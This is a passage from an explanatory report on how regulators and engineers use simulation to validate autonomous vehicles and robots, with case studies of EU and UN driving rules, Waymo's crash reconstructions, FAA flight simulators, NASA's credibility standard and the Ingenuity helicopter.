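Siemens, which sells simulation tools, explains that testing covers fewer but more realistic situations as it moves from simulation to the road. The vehicle's manufacturer then combines the evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance threshold. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-fail tests.

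This approach makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune its software to a published list of tests. But much now depends on the assessor's skill, because the manufacturer writes the safety case and chooses most of the evidence. The assessor can ask for more tests and vary the starting conditions, but only as far as the manufacturer's simulation tools allow.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says that regulators expect validation under the UN rules to include simulation, track tests and real-world tests. A European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would interpret the UN Regulation as allowing the assessor to run its own checks in simulation, provided they stay within what the simulator can do. If the assessor used the manufacturer's simulator, and it overestimated the grip on wet roads, a bus could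 pass both the manufacturer's tests and the assessor's and still slide on a real wet road. Checks run in the same simulator can show that the manufacturer reported its simulated results accurately, but not that those results hold on the road.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. On 30 July 2026 the United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to take effect in January 2027. The Global Technical Regulation has no direct force in any country. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, each country that has signed the relevant agreement should start its own process for adopting all or part of it, and explain in writing if it can't.

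### What European authorities must see for themselves

The EU has had its own rules since 2022. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), approval tests "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The approval authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, leaving out any that don't apply to the vehicle's operating conditions. They include:

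| Situation | Detail |
|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | At least 5 minutes, including a vehicle ahead that swerves |
| Pedestrian dummy crosses | Walks at 5 km/h |
| Cyclist dummy crosses | Rides at 15 km/h |
| Vehicle ahead stops | Brakes at 6 m/s² or harder |
| Harmless object in the lane, such as a manhole lid | The vehicle must not brake harder than 5 m/s² |
| Junctions and roundabouts | With and without other vehicles |

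The authority chooses the combinations of speed, distance and road curvature, so the manufacturer can't prepare for one exact test. But the tests are too short to establish how often the vehicle will crash. Five minutes of lane keeping at 50 km/h covers about 4 km, whereas measuring an injury rate takes millions of kilometres. The tests can still expose serious faults and check some of the manufacturer's claims.

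The manufacturer must satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control even in conditions that nobody tests physically. Manufacturers probably rely on simulation most for these conditions. For example, the authority sees the bus stop for a dummy on a dry track, and the manufacturer uses simulation to argue that it would also stop on a wet street at dusk. The rule against relying solely on simulation therefore guarantees some physical evidence, but not for every important condition.

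After approval, the manufacturer must report serious accidents immediately and some other problems within a month. Each year it must also show that the vehicle's performance in service is consistent with the pre-sale assessment. Engineers can use this data to check the simulator. If the simulator predicted one emergency stop per 1,000 km and the vehicles make five, they can investigate why.

The 2022 regulation remains in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March but left the clauses on simulation unchanged. Until then, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year under the EU's special scheme for driverless vehicles. The Commission has begun to lift this limit, first for vehicles that park themselves. It reasoned that the technology was ready for mass production and that UN rules on steering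 and braking now covered it.

Self-parking is also one of the easier cases to test, because the vehicle may not exceed 30 km/h and the manufacturer defines the parking areas where it works. But the vehicle must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. Testers take the smallest object it should detect and place it behind curves and at both ends of ramps, where the sensors may detect it late.

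### Assessing the simulator's credibility

The EU regulation contains a detailed procedure for deciding whether simulated results deserve any weight. A UN rule on driver assistance systems, Regulation 171, includes one under nearly the same title, in the version published on EUR-Lex. For the shuttle bus, the main steps are:

1. **Define the use.** The manufacturer describes its simulation tools, what it will test with them, and their assumptions and limits. It also justifies how much disagreement with reality it will accept.
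2. **Consider what an error could cause.** A simulator that decides whether the bus stops for pedestrians needs a full assessment. One with little influence on safety may not.
3. **Control versions and train people.** The manufacturer must be able to trace each result to the exact version that produced it, and explain why it trusts the people who validated and used the tools.
4. **Trace the data.** It documents the measurements it used to calibrate and validate the models, including their quality.
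5. **Verify the program.** Engineers look for coding errors, estimate numerical errors, and vary the inputs to find out which have the largest effect.
6. **Validate it.** They compare simulated and physical tests, for example on when the bus starts to brake, and check that the differences stay within the limits set earlier.
7. **Estimate the uncertainty.** They work out how errors in the inputs, parameters and structure of the model could affect the result, and add a safety margin where needed.
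8. **Submit it for review.** The authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests of its own.

The outcome is a description of the conditions under which the manufacturer may use the simulator as evidence, much like the validation domain described earlier.

Step 7 can change a result from a pass to a fail. Suppose the simulated bus stops 1 m short of a pedestrian, and the uncertainty in that distance has a standard deviation of 0.3 m from tyre grip, 0.4 m from detection delay and 0.5 m from simplifications in the model. If these errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is

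√(0.3² + 0.4² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 m.

A manufacturer that wanted a margin of two standard deviations would need the simulated bus to stop at least 1.4 m short. The 0.5 m figure is the least reliable of these invented numbers, because it represents what the modellers left out. The regulation suggests estimating it by comparing different models, but models can share the same mistake.

The procedure has other weak points. The manufacturer can validate the sensor models and the vehicle model separately, since the regulation allows "one or more" of several kinds of comparison and doesn't require one for the complete system. Separate checks can miss a fault, as the ground vehicle with the delayed tilt sensor showed on rough terrain. Under the regulation, the validation scenarios should also be sufficient for the simulator to "perform in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validation scope, but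 no set of comparisons can guarantee that extrapolation.

The UN rules set no minimum level of realism. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, says they require quality in proportion to the risk, and suggests that regulators avoided a fixed threshold because a simulator's accuracy depends heavily on how its users configure it. London works for a company that sells driving simulators and has an interest in demand for them, but a fixed threshold would be hard to set. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between how well a simulator predicts braking on a dry road and how well it predicts what a camera sees in fog.

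### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Manufacturers already used simulation heavily before these rules. Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019) report in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* that by February 2019 Waymo had driven more than 10 million miles on roads and more than 7 billion in simulation, about 700 times as many. Waymo's engineers can turn one situation recorded on the road, such as an awkward left turn, into thousands of tests by making changes such as speeding up an oncoming car or adding a cyclist.

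Waymo's 2021 study of fatal crashes in Chandler, mentioned earlier, instead started from crashes between human drivers. The researchers reconstructed 72 crashes from 2008 to 2017 and ran 91 simulations, because in some crashes the software could replace either driver.

| Driver replaced by the software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the dangerous situation | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
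| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

Software can earn much of the perfect score in the first row just by obeying traffic law, because people often start fatal crashes by speeding or running a red light. Responding to someone else's mistake is harder. The second row has only 39 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of crashes avoided is wide, from about 67% to 91%. In the three cases with no change, another vehicle hit the simulated Waymo car from behind.

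A 2022 follow-up study compared Waymo's software with a more demanding benchmark, a model of a human driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted. The model avoided 62.5% of a set of reconstructed crashes where the driver had to respond, and the software avoided 75%. Much of the software's advantage over real drivers may therefore come simply from monitoring the road without lapses.

The obvious objection is that Waymo developed the software, chose the simulator and analysed the results itself. Outsiders can't rerun the tests because the software is private. The crashes came from public roads and a fixed period, so Waymo could not simply pick cases its software handled well, and it published its methods. But readers still have to trust the simulated behaviour of the software and of the other drivers. For example, if a reconstruction gives the software the exact position of every car, it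 doesn't test whether the cameras would have seen those cars.

An approval authority could address some of this by requesting variations that Waymo had not chosen and comparing a few of them with track tests. The insurers' study of real crashes is a different kind of independent check because it measures what happened on the road, but it can't confirm that the software would have avoided those particular crashes in Chandler.

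### Flight simulators qualified for pilots

Coley and colleagues, who work for simulator makers, point to pilot training as an area where authorities already approve simulators. A full flight simulator has a replica cockpit that moves with the simulated aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) qualifies one in roughly this way:

1. A test crew flies an instrumented aircraft and records the pilot's control movements and the aircraft's response.
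2. Engineers feed the same control movements into the simulator.
3. They compare the two responses against fixed tolerances. In a normal climb, for example, the simulated airspeed must be within 3 knots of the real one, and the rate of climb within 5% or 100 feet per minute.
4. Pilots fly the simulator and judge whether it handles like the aircraft.
5. The operator repeats the tests regularly, because parts wear out and software changes.

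An experienced airline pilot can qualify on a new type of aircraft in one of the best simulators, without having flown the aircraft itself. The pilot's first real flight in it may carry passengers, with a training captain in the other seat. This appears to be approval of an agent from simulation alone, and it might seem to support approving a robot the same way.

But the authority already knows a great deal about the pilot, who has flown other real aircraft, perhaps for thousands of hours. Decades of training have also shown that people can carry skills from a good simulator to the cockpit. Nobody has comparable experience with newly trained vision software.

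A flight simulator is also easier to make realistic enough for a human pilot than for autonomous software. Evaluators mainly test how the simulated aircraft responds to the controls and whether the motion, sound and view seem right to a pilot. A runway with unnaturally regular concrete would hardly bother a pilot, but it might change what learned camera software recognises. To approve an autonomous aircraft, evaluators would also need to compare simulated and real sensor data, run the actual software in paired trials, and repeat some of those trials after retraining.

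The range of the flight data behind a simulator matters even when the simulator is used to train people. Aircraft makers collect little data in deep stalls, when the wings lose much of their lift, because such flights are dangerous. In 2016 the FAA tightened the requirements for simulators used in stall training, partly out of concern that pilots could learn the wrong response from an inaccurate model. Its rules distinguish the region validated by flight tests from regions based on wind tunnels or analysis, and from pure extrapolation. Instructors also get a display that shows when a pilot has taken the simulated aircraft outside the validated range. Testers of autonomous robots could similarly mark every simulated result from outside the validation domain.

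### NASA's credibility factors

NASA learned the risk of extrapolating beyond a model's test data from the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003. A piece of foam hit the shuttle during its launch that January. Engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces used to test the model. Crater predicted serious damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model usually overestimated damage. The foam had damaged the front edge of the wing, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

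NASA then wrote a general standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009. The 2008 version has eight credibility factors, each scored from 0 to 4. For a simulator of the ground vehicle, they would raise these questions:

| Factor | Question |
|---|---|
| Verification | Does the program solve its equations correctly? |
| Validation | Does simulated wheel slip match measured slip? |
| Input pedigree | Where did the values for the soil come from? |
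| Results uncertainty | How far could the calculated success rate be from the true one? |
| Results robustness | Does the answer change much if the clay is slightly wetter? |
| Use history | Have the simulator's earlier predictions proved correct? |
| Management | Do the engineers keep track of versions and changes? |
| People qualifications | Do the users understand the simulator and its limits? |

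Later versions changed the list slightly, for example by dropping the separate score for people. The factors overlap heavily with those in the EU's procedure. However, NASA reports scores to whoever makes the decision, while the EU's procedure defines the conditions in which a manufacturer may use the simulator.

The scores are most useful when decision-makers see them separately. A simulator that scores 4 for verification and 1 for validation averages 2.5, which sounds acceptable even though its code may flawlessly implement a model of the wrong soil.

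For validation, a model scores 1 if it agrees with simple reference cases, 2 if it agrees with experiments on parts of the problem, 3 if it agrees with experiments on the actual problem, and 4 if it agrees with data from real use. If a mission will do something for the first time on another planet, its model can't score 4 before launch. Good scores for the other factors don't make up for a lower validation score, as Schiaparelli's parachute model showed.

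### Ingenuity's tests and first flights

Ingenuity was a 1.8 kg helicopter that travelled to Mars with NASA's *Perseverance* rover and made its first flight in 2021. It had to fly autonomously because radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. Martian air is about 1% as dense as Earth's at sea level, and gravity is 38% as strong. No site on Earth combines these conditions with a wide Martian landscape, so engineers tested parts of the problem separately.

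| Part of the problem | How engineers tested it | What the test lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Lift in thin air | Flights in a vacuum chamber filled with carbon dioxide at Martian density | Room to fly any distance |
| Low gravity | A line from above carried about 62% of the helicopter's weight | Completely free movement |
| Wind | Hundreds of small fans blew air across the chamber | Natural gusts over real ground |
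| Long flights | Simulation, using models informed by physical tests | A comparison with a complete flight on Mars |

The chamber was about 7.6 m wide, enough to show that the rotors could lift the helicopter and that the software could keep it steady, which were the most doubtful parts of the design. A 100 m flight over sand and rocks could not fit inside, so engineers had to test camera navigation separately from the other aspects of flight and rely on simulation to connect the two.

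The early flights completed the validation on Mars itself. NASA planned up to five in about a month, and made most of them harder than the one before:

| Date in 2021 | Flight | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 19 April | Rose 3 m and hovered | 39 seconds |
| 22 April | Rose 5 m and moved 2 m sideways | 52 seconds |
| 25 April | Flew 50 m out and back | 80 seconds |
| 30 April | Flew 133 m out and back | 117 seconds |
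| 7 May | Flew 129 m to a new landing place | 108 seconds |

The first flight was close to what engineers had tried in the chamber, so a failure would have had few possible causes. Each longer flight gave them data before they took the next risk, and in effect extended the validation domain a little further.

Five successes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 45%. NASA could accept such weak evidence because Ingenuity was a technology demonstration with nobody on board, and the rover could continue its work without it.

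The helicopter's sixth flight revealed a fault that had little to do with conditions on Mars. After about 54 seconds, the system lost one image from the navigation camera, and every later image carried the wrong timestamp. The software therefore kept correcting errors that weren't there, and the helicopter rocked by more than 20°. It still landed safely, within about 5 m of the planned spot, partly because its designers had made it stop using the camera near the end of the descent. A hardware-in-the-loop test that deliberately dropped an image might have revealed the problem on Earth.

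Ingenuity went on to make 72 flights, many in conditions beyond the original plan. In the thinner air of the Martian summer, engineers had to spin the rotors faster, so they first tested the higher speed on the ground and in a short flight. The last flight, in January 2024, ended with broken rotor blades. NASA's investigation concluded that the camera system had probably failed to find enough features to follow on smooth sand, so the helicopter touched down while moving sideways too fast. Engineers had designed the system for flatter ground with more visible texture, and dozens of successful flights elsewhere had not shown that it could navigate over these dunes.

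### Why the sectors rely on simulation differently

The sectors differ mainly in how easily evaluators can reach the real environment, how serious a failure would be, whether anyone is trying to defeat the machine, and how much evaluators can learn once it is in use.

| | Road vehicles | Airline training simulators | Ingenuity | Military robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | Easy to reach | Easy for normal flight, dangerous for deep stalls | Out of reach before the mission | Enemy equipment often unavailable |
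| Cost of failure | Passengers and bystanders | Possibly hundreds of lives | One helicopter | From a cheap drone to many lives |
| Adapting opponents | Rare | Rare | None | Expected |
| Data in use | Plentiful | Plentiful | Detailed, but from one machine | Often secret or lost with the machine |

Access to the operating environment explains much of the difference in how cars and spacecraft are tested. European authorities can insist on physical tests because a test track costs little compared with developing a driverless car, and engineers can return to the road whenever the simulator looks wrong. Ingenuity's team had to rely on simulation for whatever the test chamber couldn't reproduce. Heavy use of simulation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that engineers trust it, since they may have no alternative.

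Evaluators simulate dangerous situations, such as a stalled airliner or a child running into the road, because a physical test could kill someone. The severity of a failure also raises the standard of proof, but simulation is often weakest in these situations because there is little physical data to compare it with. Aviation partly avoids this problem by collecting extensive flight data at the start and keeping experienced pilots in the cockpit. Testers of driverless cars use dummies, which are safe to hit but may not move like children.

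The greatest difference between civil and military testing is that military robots face opponents. Coley and colleagues describe the environment of driverless cars as "relatively benign" compared with the task of modelling opposing forces. An enemy can change tactics in response to a robot's design, unlike Martian air, which may be hard to model but doesn't adapt to the helicopter flying through it. This is partly why defence accreditation alone can't establish how a robot will perform in combat. People may also deliberately block a driverless car, but most road users have no reason to study its weaknesses.

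When machines produce plentiful data after deployment, regulators can start with a limited number and learn from them. If 1,500 driverless buses each covered 30,000 km in a year, they would drive 45 million km, or about 28 million miles. That could be enough to compare their injury rate with that of human drivers, though not their death rate. Passengers and bystanders bear the risk while the data accumulate, so regulators still need good evidence before the first bus carries anyone. Ingenuity's flights followed the same gradual approach with no people at risk.

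The ground vehicle could fall into more than one of these groups. A company using it to deliver supplies to remote farms could test it in similar terrain beforehand, start with a few routes and record every failure, much like the operator of a driverless bus. An army sending the same vehicle towards an enemy would have fewer chances to test it in the right terrain and might never recover the vehicles that failed.
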